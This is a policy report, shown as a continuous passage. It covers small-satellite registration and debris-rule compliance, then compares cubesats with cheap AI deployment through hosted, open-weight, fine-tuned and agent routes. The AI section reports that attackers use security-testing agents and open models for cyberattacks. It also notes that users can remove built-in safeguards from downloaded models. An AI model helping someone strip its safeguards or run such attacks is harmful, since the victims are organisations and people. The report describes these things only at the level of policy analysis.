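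Other volunteers work from documents. Gunter Krebs, for example, recognised Swarm's satellites from the company's filings. Commercial trackers such as LeoLabs can check positions independently of the military.

None of these groups has a duty to identify anything, and each method has a weakness. Listening works only if the satellite transmits, so a cubesat that was dead on release is the hardest to identify, since it cannot report its position either. Filings are public only where a regulator publishes them. Commercial trackers can supply better positions, but a precise orbit doesn't identify the owner. The easiest remedy is cooperation before launch, with integrators passing on the release order and operators giving trackers their contact details and first position measurements. ESA noted that rideshares can delay identification when nobody coordinates the release with the operators of the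 satellites on board.

### Reminders and simpler procedures

Nearly half of the missing entries appeared to come from oversight or confusion over who was responsible, so reminders should help, and some evidence suggests that they do. In December 1994 McDowell, an astronomer, began publishing the *Unregistered Satellites Hall of Shame*, a web page listing missing satellites and the country that ought to register each of them. Canada and France registered all of their missing satellites after the first edition, and Spain and South Korea followed in 1996. Germany, a major offender in the early editions, became one of the most reliable countries. McDowell cannot prove that the list caused these changes, but it plausibly achieved more than the treaty's own procedures, which included no way to notify governments of satellites they had forgotten to register.

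UNOOSA has since taken up similar work with British funding. For its 2023 study, it asked officials from 46 countries about their procedures, which led countries to register old satellites and to add or update about 50 national contact points. Some countries said they had put licensing, ITU filing and registration in a single office. That should help small operators more than any change to the treaty, because a university's application for one approval then starts the other steps. In 2025 UNOOSA followed up with a *Toolkit on Good Registration Practices* for governments.

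However, China, Israel, Spain and Saudi Arabia did not take part in the study, and they accounted for 50 of the 63 payloads that McDowell attributed to governments with no recent reports. Guidance can help governments that want to comply but do not know how. It is less clear what it can do for the rest.

UNOOSA also planned to digitise the register in 2024 and build an online portal for submissions, which would help with the clerical backlog. Progress has been slower than it hoped. In February 2026 its searchable online index, which dates from 2001, was unavailable because of changes to the office's website. The documents were still public, but finding one cubesat among them is slow. Chernykh has suggested adding a column that shows which constellation a satellite belongs to, and asking countries that operate a satellite without being a launching state to send information under a more general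 article of the Outer Space Treaty. Both changes would bring the register closer to showing who operates each satellite.

### Should someone be made responsible?

Jakhu and colleagues proposed a default to end the confusion between launching states, perhaps by giving the main responsibility for registration to the country whose rocket carried the satellite. Every satellite is launched on a rocket, and there are far fewer launching countries than satellite owners. But under the Outer Space Treaty, the registering state keeps jurisdiction and control over the object, and a launch country may have no authority over a foreign university and no way to command its satellite. Because American companies launch most small satellites, the United States would register hundreds that it does not supervise. A narrower default might work better, in which the launch country registers a satellite only if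 the other states involved have not agreed within a fixed time.

Masson-Zwaan and colleagues recommend that countries make registration by the launching state a condition of market access for commercial satellites. A company that wanted customers in the United States would then have to show the FCC that some government had registered its satellites. This would give the company a commercial reason to press its ministry to register them, so ministries would hear from companies at home as well as from the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs in Vienna.

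The proposal suits large operators better than small ones. Only a government can register a satellite, so an official's delay could cost a start-up revenue, and start-ups are the least able to wait. Registration also happens after launch, so a new satellite would lack permission to serve customers for part of its short working life. Regulators could avoid both problems by accepting a government's written promise, made before launch, to register the satellite within a set period. Even then, the proposal would not affect a university that doesn't need access to foreign markets.

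## Did small operators follow the rules on space debris?

Nearly all of the smallest satellites now meet the oldest international rule on debris, usually without any action by their owners, because air drag brings them down in time. Specialists call this natural compliance. Small satellites did much worse in the rule's first decade, and the improvement since then seems to come more from the altitudes at which rockets released them than from any change in the rules.

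### The 25-year and five-year limits

In 2002 the Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee, a technical forum of national space agencies, published guidelines calling for satellites to leave low Earth orbit within 25 years of the end of their mission. A cubesat that works for three years and falls out of orbit twenty years later therefore complies. The guidelines are not binding by themselves, but ESA noted that governments and standards bodies used them as a basis for laws and technical standards. The 25-year limit therefore binds a university or start-up only through its own country's licence.

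In the United States, the FCC has required satellite applicants since 2004 to disclose how their satellites will avoid releasing objects, exploding or colliding, and how they will leave orbit. The agency judged these plans against the 25-year limit until September 2022, when it adopted a five-year limit for satellites launched from late September 2024.

In 2023, ESA adopted its own five-year limit. It also required that a satellite's total chance of hitting anything larger than 1 cm, from the end of its mission until re-entry, stay below 1 in 1,000. The FCC uses the same 1 in 1,000 threshold but counts only objects of 10 cm or more, which are far less common than smaller fragments. ESA's standard binds only its own projects, though the agency hopes others will follow it.

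Part 100 keeps the five-year limit, but applicants will certify that their satellites "will be designed and operated to de-orbit" in time, rather than that they will de-orbit in time. Amazon and the satellite company Telesat had objected that no operator can guarantee future events, and the FCC agreed. The operating rule also gains an exception for the catastrophic failure of a satellite's components. This matters most to operators who use engines to bring satellites down, because a failed engine can leave a satellite in orbit too long. A cubesat that relies on drag falls on much the same schedule whether or not it still works.

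Some other conditions become looser for small operators and some become stricter. Part 100 raises the permitted risk of injuring someone on the ground from zero to 1 in 10,000, so a small part that might survive re-entry no longer rules a satellite out. A satellite thinner than 10 cm can also qualify if its operator explains how others will track it. But every applicant that will use a low orbit must now say whether each satellite has at least a 90% chance of successful disposal. That threshold is easy to meet for a cubesat that drag will bring down and harder for one that needs a device to work at the end of its mission. University teams with experimental licences will have to supply the same debris information as companies.

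The FCC will also let an applicant postpone its full debris plan until six months before the satellite is fitted to the rocket. The applicant must first certify that the finished satellite will meet every criterion, and cannot begin operations until the agency approves the plan. NASA warned that designs are harder to change at that stage. The FCC replied that it would offer the option only to applicants who could make every certification, which excludes anyone who needs a waiver. Rideshare customers may benefit more from another change, which lets an application cover a range of altitudes so that a team does not have to know its exact flight when it applies.

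After launch, operators will have to follow their plans, report significant changes within 30 days and file a safety report twice a year covering collision warnings, satellites that have stopped working and re-entries. That is a light task for a company with a regulatory department, but a student team with one cubesat will have to keep filing after its members have graduated. The FCC allowed its Space Bureau to reduce the burden and to take fleet size into account.

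The agency has not yet decided whether satellites must be able to avoid collisions all the way down to re-entry. It asked for comment on that idea and on whether any such rule should apply only to constellations above a certain size. Few nanosatellites have propulsion, so a rule that covered every satellite would force most nanosatellite teams to buy an engine or find another way to steer.

### How drag brings a satellite down

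The air at 500 km is extremely thin, but a satellite moves through it so fast that the small losses add up. For a satellite in a circular orbit, the height lost on each trip around the Earth is approximately:

Δa = 2π × (C_D × A / m) × ρ × a²

- **Δa** is the height lost per orbit, in metres.
- **C_D** is the drag coefficient, a number without units that depends on the satellite's shape and surface.
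- **A** is the area that the satellite presents to the air, in square metres.
- **m** is its mass, in kilograms.
- **ρ** is the density of the air, in kilograms per cubic metre.
- **a** is the distance from the centre of the Earth to the satellite, in metres.

The formula comes from the energy that drag removes. The drag force is ½ρv²C_D A, where v is the satellite's speed, and the energy lost per orbit is this force times the orbit's length, 2πa. A satellite in a circular orbit has a total energy of −GMm/2a, where G is the gravitational constant and M is the Earth's mass, and its speed follows v² = GM/a. If we set the energy lost equal to the change in orbital energy, GM cancels out, which gives the formula above.

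The 3U cubesat with soil sensors from the licensing example measures 10 by 10 by 34 cm and weighs 4 kg. Cubesats without steering usually tumble, so A has to be an average. Oltrogge and Leveque, in *An Evaluation of CubeSat Orbital Decay*, a 2011 conference presentation, estimated it as half the total area of three perpendicular faces. For this cubesat, that is half of 0.010 + 0.034 + 0.034, or 0.039 square metres. They also calculated C_D from the observed descent of real cubesats and found that it was typically between 2.0 and 3.0. With C_D at 2.4, the term in brackets is 0.0234 square metres per kilogram.

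The remaining inputs depend on altitude. The table uses typical air densities for a moderately active Sun.

| | 500 km | 650 km |
|---|---|---|
| Air density (kg per cubic metre) | 5 × 10⁻¹³ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Distance from Earth's centre | 6,871 km | 7,021 km |
| Height lost per orbit | 3.5 m | 0.43 m |
| Height lost in the first year | about 19 km | about 2.3 km |
| Approximate time to fall | 3 years | 32 years |

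The satellite falls faster as it sinks because the air gets denser, by a factor of about 2.7 for every 60 to 75 km of descent at these heights. Dividing that distance by the altitude lost in the first year gives the rough times in the last row. Released at 500 km, the cubesat would easily meet both limits. Released at 650 km, it would exceed the five-year limit by decades and probably the 25-year limit too, even after a mission of several years.

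The same method gives this cubesat a ceiling of about 630 km if it must fall within 25 years, and about 525 km if it must fall within five. These ceilings are approximate because an active Sun can make the air at 500 km around ten times denser than a quiet one, and nobody can forecast solar activity decades ahead. Oltrogge and Leveque called attempts to do so over 25 years "doomed to fail". ESA calculates each uncertain descent from many starting points across the Sun's 11-year cycle and, for roughly circular orbits, takes the middle result.

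A heavier satellite of the same size also takes longer to fall. A 3U cubesat at the current standard's 6 kg limit would take 50% longer, or about five years from 500 km. A team that adds batteries late in the project can therefore turn a comfortable margin into a doubtful one without changing the orbit.

Small satellites do not automatically fall out of orbit faster than large ones. A 400 kg satellite with an average cross-section of 3.9 square metres has the same ratio of area to mass as the 4 kg cubesat, so it would fall at the same rate from the same orbit. If cubesats have a better record than large satellites, the main reason is probably their orbits.

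### Four measurements of compliance

Oltrogge and Leveque examined the 47 cubesats placed in orbit since 2003. They had unusually good information on mass and shape because cubesats are standardised, and they tested several computer models of orbital decay against the tracking data. Only 38% of the cubesats had orbital lifetimes that met the standard. The sample was small, and most of the lifetimes were predictions because few cubesats had yet fallen, but the shortfall was too large for modelling errors alone to explain. Oltrogge and Leveque pointed in particular to cubesats flying as secondary payloads, which meant that the main customer's needs decided their altitude.

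In 2015 NASA found that about one cubesat in five broke the 25-year guideline. The share was more than a third among cubesats from outside the United States, so it must have been below one in five among American ones.

*Sun-synchronous spacecraft compliance with international space debris guidelines* (Schild and Noomen, 2022) covers satellites of every size, but only in Sun-synchronous orbits. For satellites that could steer, Schild and Noomen used an algorithm to search the tracking data for manoeuvres and find when each one stopped operating. For the rest, they estimated the end of the mission from the satellite's mass and design lifetime. They then calculated how long each satellite would remain in orbit afterwards. Among satellites under 10 kg, 86% met the 25-year limit, compared with 35% of heavier ones. Compliance across all sizes was between 20% and 40% before 2014 and reached 95%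 in 2018.

ESA's May 2026 survey covers all of low Earth orbit and includes missions that ended as late as 2024. It separates results by weight, and the table gives the figures for missions that ended since 2020.

| Mass of satellite | Met 25-year limit | Met it without acting | Met 5-year limit | Met it without acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 kg | 99% | 99% | 92% | 92% |
| 10 to 100 kg | 88% | 87% | 67% | 67% |
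| 100 to 1,000 kg | 92% | 40% | 88% | 36% |
| Over 1,000 kg | 57% | 37% | about 40% | 24% |

Almost all satellites up to 10 kg that met the limits did so naturally, without actively lowering their orbits. Under the 25-year limit, 99.0% complied naturally, another 0.1% complied after lowering their orbits, and 0.9% failed. Under the five-year limit, 91.6% complied naturally and 8.3% failed.

Satellites between 10 and 100 kg, the next class up, are more worrying. One in eight will stay in orbit for more than 25 years after its mission, and about a third will stay for more than five years. Operators tried to remove just over 1% of them from orbit, successfully or not. These satellites can cost far more than a cubesat, and many belong to small companies and young space agencies. Figures for cubesats alone leave them out, and a total for all satellites under 1,000 kg would hide their poor record,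 because broadband constellations dominate the class from 100 to 1,000 kg and usually lower their satellites' orbits on purpose.

### Why the figures differ

The share of small satellites that failed the 25-year test falls from 62% in 2011 to less than 1% in ESA's survey. Changes in behaviour explain only part of that fall, because the four studies measured different groups.

The figures cover different periods. Oltrogge and Leveque studied the first cubesats, most of them launched as extras on rockets bound for high orbits, while ESA's latest figures cover missions that ended between 2020 and 2024. The figures also cover different orbits. Cubesats released from the International Space Station, at roughly 400 km, fall out of orbit within about a year. ESA's total includes them, but Schild and Noomen's does not, because the station's orbit is not Sun-synchronous. Planet, an American imaging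 company, has launched hundreds of satellites that each weigh about 5 kg, many of them from the station, so one experienced operator's decisions can count hundreds of times in the totals.

The studies also had to estimate when a satellite without propulsion stopped working, since tracking data do not show it. ESA assigns such a satellite a mission length taken from satellites of the same type that could manoeuvre. Schild and Noomen used mass and design lifetime instead. A cubesat that broke down on its first day may therefore appear in either study as having worked for years. This error can change the result for a satellite near a limit, but it matters little at 450 km, where a satellite passes whatever its mission length, or at 800 km, where it fails.

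The period each of ESA's figures covers is also unclear. ESA labels its charts 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2020 and describes them as a breakdown by decade, but the numbers make more sense if each chart covers every mission that ended from that year onwards. The 1990 chart for satellites of 100 to 1,000 kg shows that a third lowered their orbits even though they already complied. Operators of today's broadband constellations retire satellites that way, but such a large share would be very strange for the 1990s.

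If the charts are cumulative, they understate the improvement. The chart labelled 2010 shows 2.8% of satellites up to 10 kg failing the 25-year limit. If half of the missions in that chart ended after 2020, when the failure rate was 0.9%, the rate for the 2010s alone would be about 4.7%. The same calculation for the five-year limit gives a failure rate of about 30% in the 2010s, against 8.3% since 2020. These figures are illustrative because the exact split is unknown, but they suggest that small satellites moved to noticeably lower orbits between the two decades.

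### Did the rules cause the improvement?

The timing suggests that small operators were not simply following the rules. The 25-year guideline dates from 2002 and the FCC's disclosure rule from 2004, yet compliance in Sun-synchronous orbit was still between 20% and 40% until 2014. It then rose to 95% within about four years, although the international limit had not changed. The FCC's 600 km limit for streamlined licences and its five-year rule both came after the rise. The good results ESA reports on the five-year limit cannot be a response to the FCC's rule, because that rule applies only to satellites launched from late September 2024 and ESA's satellite data stop at the end of that year.

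Schild and Noomen found that satellites complied mostly because their orbits were low enough to decay naturally, and less because of manoeuvres at the end of the mission. This fits ESA's figures for the smallest satellites. The remaining question is why small satellites ended up in lower orbits.

Some small satellites complied because they were released from the space station. Astronauts have released cubesats from it regularly since 2012, and at that altitude the formula gives a loss of about 15 metres per orbit, so a typical cubesat re-enters the atmosphere in less than a year. NASA chose the station's orbit for other reasons, but a team releasing a cubesat there would meet the 25-year guideline even without knowing about it. These releases cannot explain the rise that Schild and Noomen measured, because they counted only Sun-synchronous satellites.

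For those satellites, the most likely explanation is that launches to lower Sun-synchronous orbits became common. In February 2017 an Indian rocket released 104 satellites at about 500 km, 88 of which belonged to Planet. Imaging companies have a commercial reason to fly low, because a camera closer to the ground takes sharper pictures, and the smaller customers on board went to the same altitude. The orbit chosen for one launch can therefore determine whether a hundred satellites comply. Regular rideshare flights have since made orbits between about 500 and 600 km the usual choice.

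The rules may still have had an effect. A licensing agency that asks for a debris plan gives teams a reason to turn down a flight to 700 km, and it gives launch companies a reason to offer lower orbits that more customers can use. GTOSat, the NASA cubesat that lost its place on a rocket, shows that the 25-year limit could keep a satellite on the ground. NASA's 2015 figures might also be evidence of an effect, since American cubesats did better than foreign ones and the FCC had been asking for debris plans for a decade. But American operators also made heavy use of the space station, which would have produced the same gap even without the FCC's requests.

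Counting the teams that refused a high launch, or paid for a lower one, to get a licence would test the rules better than comparing satellites from strict and lenient countries on the same rocket. Satellites on the same rocket share an altitude, so they will mostly pass or fail together. Tracking data cannot identify those teams, however, because it does not include satellites that never flew. On the available evidence, the rules probably discouraged some bad choices, but compliance depended mostly on the launch market and atmospheric drag.

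If operators comply because suitable flights are cheap, compliance could fall when those flights change. Once Falcon 9 rideshares end, the integrators that replace them will choose altitudes to suit the customers who pay most. If a large customer wants 650 km, small teams on the same flight will face the problem that Oltrogge and Leveque described in 2011. A firm rule will then matter more than it did when most flights went to low altitudes.

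### Many satellites, each within the limit

The limits apply to each satellite separately, so they suit a university with a single cubesat better than a company with a fleet. A fleet can pose a serious combined risk even if every satellite in it complies. If a hundred satellites each had the permitted 1 in 1,000 risk of hitting a large object, the chance of at least one collision would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. A cubesat's risk is usually far below the limit, because it is a small target and does not stay in orbit for long, so a hundred real cubesats would be much safer than this.

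The standard that makes cubesats cheap also makes them easy to produce in large numbers, and every extra satellite adds to the risk for other operators. Oltrogge and Leveque worried about this early on. They asked whether swarms of cubesats were a good idea and concluded that they were, "if done right".

During the part 100 consultation, NASA made a related proposal that large constellations use propulsion to leave orbit and keep the ability to reduce collision risk until they were very low, at perhaps 250 km. The FCC declined for the time being because neither agency had defined a large constellation. It was reasonable not to invent a number without evidence, but a company with eighty cubesats and no engines will still be able to certify each one separately, and the per-satellite limits don't require it to add up the total risk.

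Natural compliance also limits only how long a satellite stays in orbit. A cubesat released at 550 km descends through the altitudes between 400 and 600 km, where ESA found high concentrations of active, manoeuvrable satellites. Other operators have to steer around the cubesat even though it meets the disposal rule. ESA's second condition, on total collision risk, addresses this problem more directly than a time limit does.

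The wider debris problem depends much more on heavy satellites, which produce far more fragments when they break up. Only 57% of satellites over 1,000 kg whose missions have ended since 2020 will leave low orbit within 25 years. ESA concluded that global compliance was still too low and that even meeting the common target of 90% successful disposal would not reduce the amount of debris. If current trends in launches and break-ups continue, it expects the long-term risk in low orbit to reach four times its first target for sustainability, and full compliance by cubesat teams would do little to change that.

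### What the five-year limit costs small operators

ESA's figures give a rough idea of how many operators would have had to change their plans if the five-year limit had applied earlier. Among satellites up to 10 kg, about one in twelve would have missed the limit, compared with one in a hundred under the old one. Among those from 10 to 100 kg, the failure rate would have risen from about 12% to 33%. Across all objects, compliance with the two limits differs by only about ten percentage points, which ESA took as a sign that the world could meet the stricter one. For satellites from 10 to 100 kg, the difference is about twenty points.

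An operator can usually solve the problem by flying lower, if it can find a launch to a lower orbit, but the satellite won't last as long. The 3U cubesat at 500 km burns up after only about three years, so a company selling data would have to replace it more often than one at 600 km. The shorter life doesn't matter for a student project that lasts a year.

A team that has to fly higher can add drag instead. The cubesat would need an average cross-section more than six times larger, or about a quarter of a square metre, to come down from 650 km in five years instead of 32. A folded sail could provide that, and Oltrogge and Leveque suggested looking at such devices in 2011. But a sail has to open after the mission, perhaps years after launch, and a cubesat that was dead on arrival may never open it. Unlike natural decay from a lower orbit, a sail can fail, and the team would have to show the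 FCC a 90% chance of success. An engine can also fail, and it costs more.

The remaining option is a waiver, but an application that requests one loses its presumption of approval. Part 100 therefore gives the fastest treatment to satellites that drag will remove from orbit, which is sensible. The burden falls mainly on small teams whose science needs a higher orbit, or who discover late that the only flight they can afford goes too high.

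### The DISH fine

In 2023 DISH, a large operator, paid $150,000 in the FCC's first penalty over space debris. Its satellite EchoStar-7 had launched in 2002 into geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km up, where there is no air to bring a satellite down. Operators are supposed to use the last of the fuel to push such satellites into a higher graveyard orbit. In 2012 the FCC approved DISH's plan to retire EchoStar-7 about 300 km above its working orbit. In February 2022 DISH realised that the satellite had too little fuel left, and it reached only about 122 km above that orbit. DISH admitted liability and agreed to a compliance plan.

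DISH had a licence, an approved disposal plan and a satellite that worked for two decades. The plan failed because it depended on an accurate estimate of the remaining fuel and a manoeuvre at the end of the satellite's life. Large satellites in low orbit have a similar weakness, which helps explain why they comply less often than cubesats. Few cubesat teams have to carry out such a manoeuvre, so the difference in compliance is weak evidence about which operators are more conscientious.

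The FCC could fine DISH because the breach was visible as soon as the satellite stopped short of its disposal orbit. In low orbit, it takes much longer to confirm that an operator has broken a disposal promise. A satellite whose mission ended in 2005 has until 2030 to meet the 25-year limit, so almost every compliance figure for that limit is a forecast. By the time a cubesat is overdue, the start-up that built it may have closed, and students who worked on it will have left their university. The five-year limit shortens the wait, but the first American satellites it covers will not be overdue until about 2030. For small operators, the FCC can do the most good before launch, when a team can still choose a lower orbit.

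## How does deploying AI cheaply differ from launching a cubesat?

The checks that changed what small satellite operators did mostly came before launch, while operators still needed a licence or a place on a rocket. Someone on a modest budget can often use AI without either kind of permission, though some ways of using it go through a company that can refuse service.

### Four cheap routes

The simplest route is a hosted model, which runs on a provider's computers. The customer sends it text over the internet and pays by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word. The customer needs only an account and a way to pay, but the provider can close the account.

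Using AI for a small job can cost far less than launching a cubesat, though prices vary widely between models. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in a test of web page design. Its list price was $4.40 per million tokens of output, against $50 for Fable 5. These figures come from a report by Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarised in *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026). A charity that wanted 500-token summaries of 10,000 letters, or five million tokens in all, would pay $22 with GLM-5.2 or $250 with Fable 5, plus the charge for processing the letters. Launching the soil-sensor cubesat would cost $28,000.

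AI models have mostly become cheaper to use. The lowest price for a model as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship of 2023, fell by a factor of about 60 in 45 months, according to *The state of open source AI* (2026) by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models. Mozilla also recorded an increase in August 2026, when the Chinese developer DeepSeek more than doubled its output prices.

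The second route is to download an open-weight model and run it. After the download, the user needs nothing more from the developer, and the main limit is hardware. In August 2025, the research group Epoch AI found that models that fit on a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year earlier or less (*Open-weight models*). The strongest open-weight models need more powerful hardware. On one index of general ability, Mozilla put the best model for a single server ten points below the overall leader and the best for a single graphics card 23 points below.

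People without the hardware to run an open-weight model can rent it from a host, and several hosts may offer the same model, so a customer turned away by one can try another. Epoch AI's test records, for example, list DeepSeek-V3.2 from both DeepSeek and the American host Fireworks.

Fine-tuning, the third route, means training an existing model further on one's own examples. A clinic might do this so that a model writes letters in the clinic's format. It costs far less than training from scratch, because the model has already learned to handle language. Developers often publish the result, which Hugging Face counts as a derivative of the original. In August 2026 Hugging Face listed 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and 180 to 210 more were appearing each day, according to Constellation Research. By the end of November there were more than 170,000.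 Some are only compressed copies that run on smaller machines, so the total overstates how many people have changed what Qwen does. People also modify models that others have already modified. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of downloads on Hugging Face went to models at least two steps removed from the original.

The fourth route is to run an agent, a program that lets a model take a series of actions, such as running commands or editing files. The model behind it can be hosted or downloaded. Agents reduce the skill a user needs. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* noted that some non-technical people may still find the coding agent Claude Code daunting to install, but that this barrier is dropping quickly, partly because chatbots can help.

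### How far cheap AI lags behind the best

Small satellites will continue to do less than large ones because their size limits their cameras and power. In AI, the gap closes with time. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. The average gap on its index, which combines many test results, was eight points, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

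Other estimates differ. Hugging Face put the lag at two to five months. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months for cyber skills, meaning the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. The UK's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found that open models lag closed ones by eight to ten months on tests with private questions and by four to six months on tests with public ones. Developers can train their models on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide. On any of these estimates, a small actor can expect to download within a year a model roughly as capable as those only a few companies offer now.

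### What small actors have done with AI

Much of what small actors do with AI is useful, and some of it would not have interested a large company. Mozilla's examples include a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. East African farmers photograph cassava leaves and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on their phones without a signal. Mozilla chose these cases to support its argument, but they still show why developers release small models that anyone can keep.

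Attackers have the same tools. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks (Alexander Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents, and the attackers were using agent software designed for authorised security testing. The NCSC said costs had fallen largely because such software was widely available, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", which give customers unauthorised access to hosted models.

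The agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run in large numbers. But the NCSC found that they exploited no new weaknesses and gave a typical attacker no new capability. They were also easy to detect because they were noisy, although future versions might be stealthier. Ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

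The NCSC gave no count of incidents, so the size of the rise is unknown. The rise is also very recent. Three weeks earlier, officials had said experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered weaknesses, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). Not all the attackers were poor or inexperienced, since the FBI had warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using one of the tools. The NCSC's account is therefore good evidence that cheap AI helps attackers, but weaker evidence about how many new attackers it has created.

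RAND's report is more relevant to newcomers because it concluded that agents make attacks feasible for novices. Its researchers also said that tests should include defenders who respond to attacks. Success against an undefended system may not carry over to a well-run one.

### Seven points of comparison

| Feature | Small satellites | Cheap AI |
|---|---|---|
| Number of deployments | 390 cubesats launched in 2025 | About 2,500 new public models a day on one website; nobody counts the copies in use |
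| Physical bottleneck | A place on a rocket, from one of a few companies | None for a small downloaded model beyond an ordinary computer; a server for the largest |
| Visible to outsiders? | Yes, by radar, though identifying the owner can take months | Hosts can see hosted use; a private copy is visible only through its effects |
| Can anyone recall it? | No, but drag removes satellites in the lowest orbits | A provider can withdraw a hosted model; nobody can recall downloaded copies |
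| How long harm lasts | From months to centuries, depending on altitude | Copies last indefinitely; the danger falls if defenders fix the weaknesses |
| Who suffers | Mostly other satellite operators | People and organisations in any sector or country |
| Carelessness or intent | Mostly inexperience; Swarm was an exception | Mostly intent in the cyberattack reports; careless harm is harder to count |

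According to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, the number of public models on Hugging Face rose from 2.43 to 2.96 million in the first seven months of 2026, or about 2,500 a day. At that rate, developers publish as many models in a day and a quarter as the total number of cubesats launched before 2026. Hugging Face had 13 million users in 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026), compared with about 300 smallsat operators. A regulator could never examine each model the way the FCC has examined satellite applications.

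Most of these models are rarely used, however. About 86% have been downloaded fewer than 200 times, and 1.5% account for 99.2% of all downloads. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, excluded new and very small models and found that only 66,909 of the remaining 967,002 had at least two "likes" from users. Smallsats are similarly concentrated, since Starlink accounts for most of the active ones. But Starlink launches satellites for its own use, whereas Alibaba publishes models that many thousands of other people adapt. A rule for the few developers of popular models would therefore also affect the small actors who adapt those models, while a rule for Starlink could not affect university cubesats in this way.

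Hardware slows small actors down but doesn't give anyone the power to refuse them. In a survey of 1,411 developers published by Mozilla, 27% named the cost of computing as an obstacle to using open models, and 23% named the difficulty of setup. These obstacles are more like a cubesat team's limited budget than its need for a launch company. Small models avoid most of them. Models with fewer than a billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, account for 83% of downloads where the size is known, compared with 1% for models with more than 100 billion. Models that small are far weaker than the ones that worry security agencies. But the main obstacle to running the most capable open-weight models is the need for a powerful server, which many users would have to rent, so cloud companies may have some of a launch company's power to refuse.

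AI has no equivalent of the radars that track satellites. Download counts are a poor substitute, because automated programs fetch the same model repeatedly, as Wu and colleagues noted, and because someone who has downloaded a model can copy it without contacting Hugging Face again. Derivatives are hard to count too. *The ATOM Report* (2026) identified them by a label on each model's page that names its parent, so it missed modified models without the label. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports that Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives in August 2026, about twice Hugging Face's figure for the same month. A count of cubesats in orbit could not be wrong by that much. Outsiders can sometimes detect what a model does, as the noisy attacks on British organisations showed, but only after someone has become a target.

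Hosted models are easy to withdraw. Rai mentioned a brief ban in the summer of 2026 on overseas access to Claude Fable 5, which would have been meaningless if foreign users had already had their own copies. Alibaba reported three billion downloads of its open-weight models in six months. If someone found a serious flaw in one, Alibaba could publish a better version and ask people to switch, but the old copies would still work. Built-in safeguards do not solve this because users can remove them, as Semafor pointed out.

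A dead cubesat at 500 km falls out of orbit within a few years, but a downloaded model never decays, and it loses none of its ability when a better one appears. An old model can become less dangerous to an organisation that repairs a weakness the model could exploit, though not to a neighbour that has put off the repair. Damage already done may be permanent, as when thieves publish private records.

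Harm falls on strangers in both fields. A satellite operator can at least look up who else uses its orbit, and those operators have a reason to agree on rules. The organisations that reported attacks to the NCSC came from several sectors and shared only weak defences and an internet connection. They have no equivalent of the ITU to complain to.

The last row of the table is the least certain. Security agencies hear about attacks, so their reports describe people who mean harm. A small firm whose chatbot gives bad advice may never appear in the statistics. Victims' carelessness also plays a part in the attacks. In November 2026 the NCSC blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed. Still, the difference from satellites matters for policy. Reminders and simpler forms can help an inexperienced satellite team, but they would not stop a criminal, who knows the rule as Swarm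 did and, unlike Swarm, has no future licences to lose.

### What other analogies offer

Satellites are one of many comparisons people have used for AI. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI law and policy, collected more than fifty in *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors and Why They Matter for Policy* (2023). He argued that the choice of comparison matters because each one makes some policies look natural and others easy to overlook. People who think of AI as a weapon will look for treaties and inspectors, while those who think of it as a consumer product will look for safety standards and lawsuits.

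People who want strict control of AI usually compare it to nuclear weapons. International inspectors can check on nuclear programmes because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are scarce, hard to make and detectable. The nearest equivalent in AI is the large stock of specialised chips needed to train a leading model. But anyone can copy a trained model for almost nothing, which is not true of uranium. The comparison therefore helps somewhat in thinking about a few large developers, but very little in thinking about the people who download their models.

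In aviation, regulators certify an aircraft's design before it carries passengers, investigators publish the causes of crashes, and an authority can ground every aircraft of a faulty type. Regulators could treat hosted AI models in much the same way, since a provider can change or withdraw its model for all customers at once. Grounding would fail for an open-weight model, whose provider cannot do this.

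Biological research is closer to diffuse AI deployment in one respect, because a small laboratory can do dangerous work and a pathogen that escapes copies itself. But biologists still need samples, equipment and practical skill, and many order DNA from commercial suppliers, who can screen the orders. Those suppliers are gatekeepers, as launch companies are for satellites.

The smallsat record adds detailed evidence about hundreds of first-time operators, many of them students, including which rules they missed and why. Newcomers are the part of the AI problem on which nuclear treaties have the least to offer. Satellites are a weak guide to intentional misuse, because the record contains only one well-documented case of an operator defying a refusal.

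### Limit access or prepare for it?

Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so some researchers want to stop the most capable ones from being released. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Elizabeth Seger and colleagues accepted that open release had served software well and that most models could stay open. But they argued that some future models might be too dangerous to publish, at least at first, and that developers could offer outsiders supervised access instead. Their argument requires only a few malicious users and a harm serious enough that society could not easily recover from it.

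Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, disagreed in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025). She argued that the first company to reach a given level of AI ability spends a great deal, but the cost of matching it then drops quickly. Preventing everyone else from gaining that ability would require increasingly intrusive controls on ordinary computing. Toner proposed using the time before the ability spreads, which she called an adaptation buffer, to strengthen defences.

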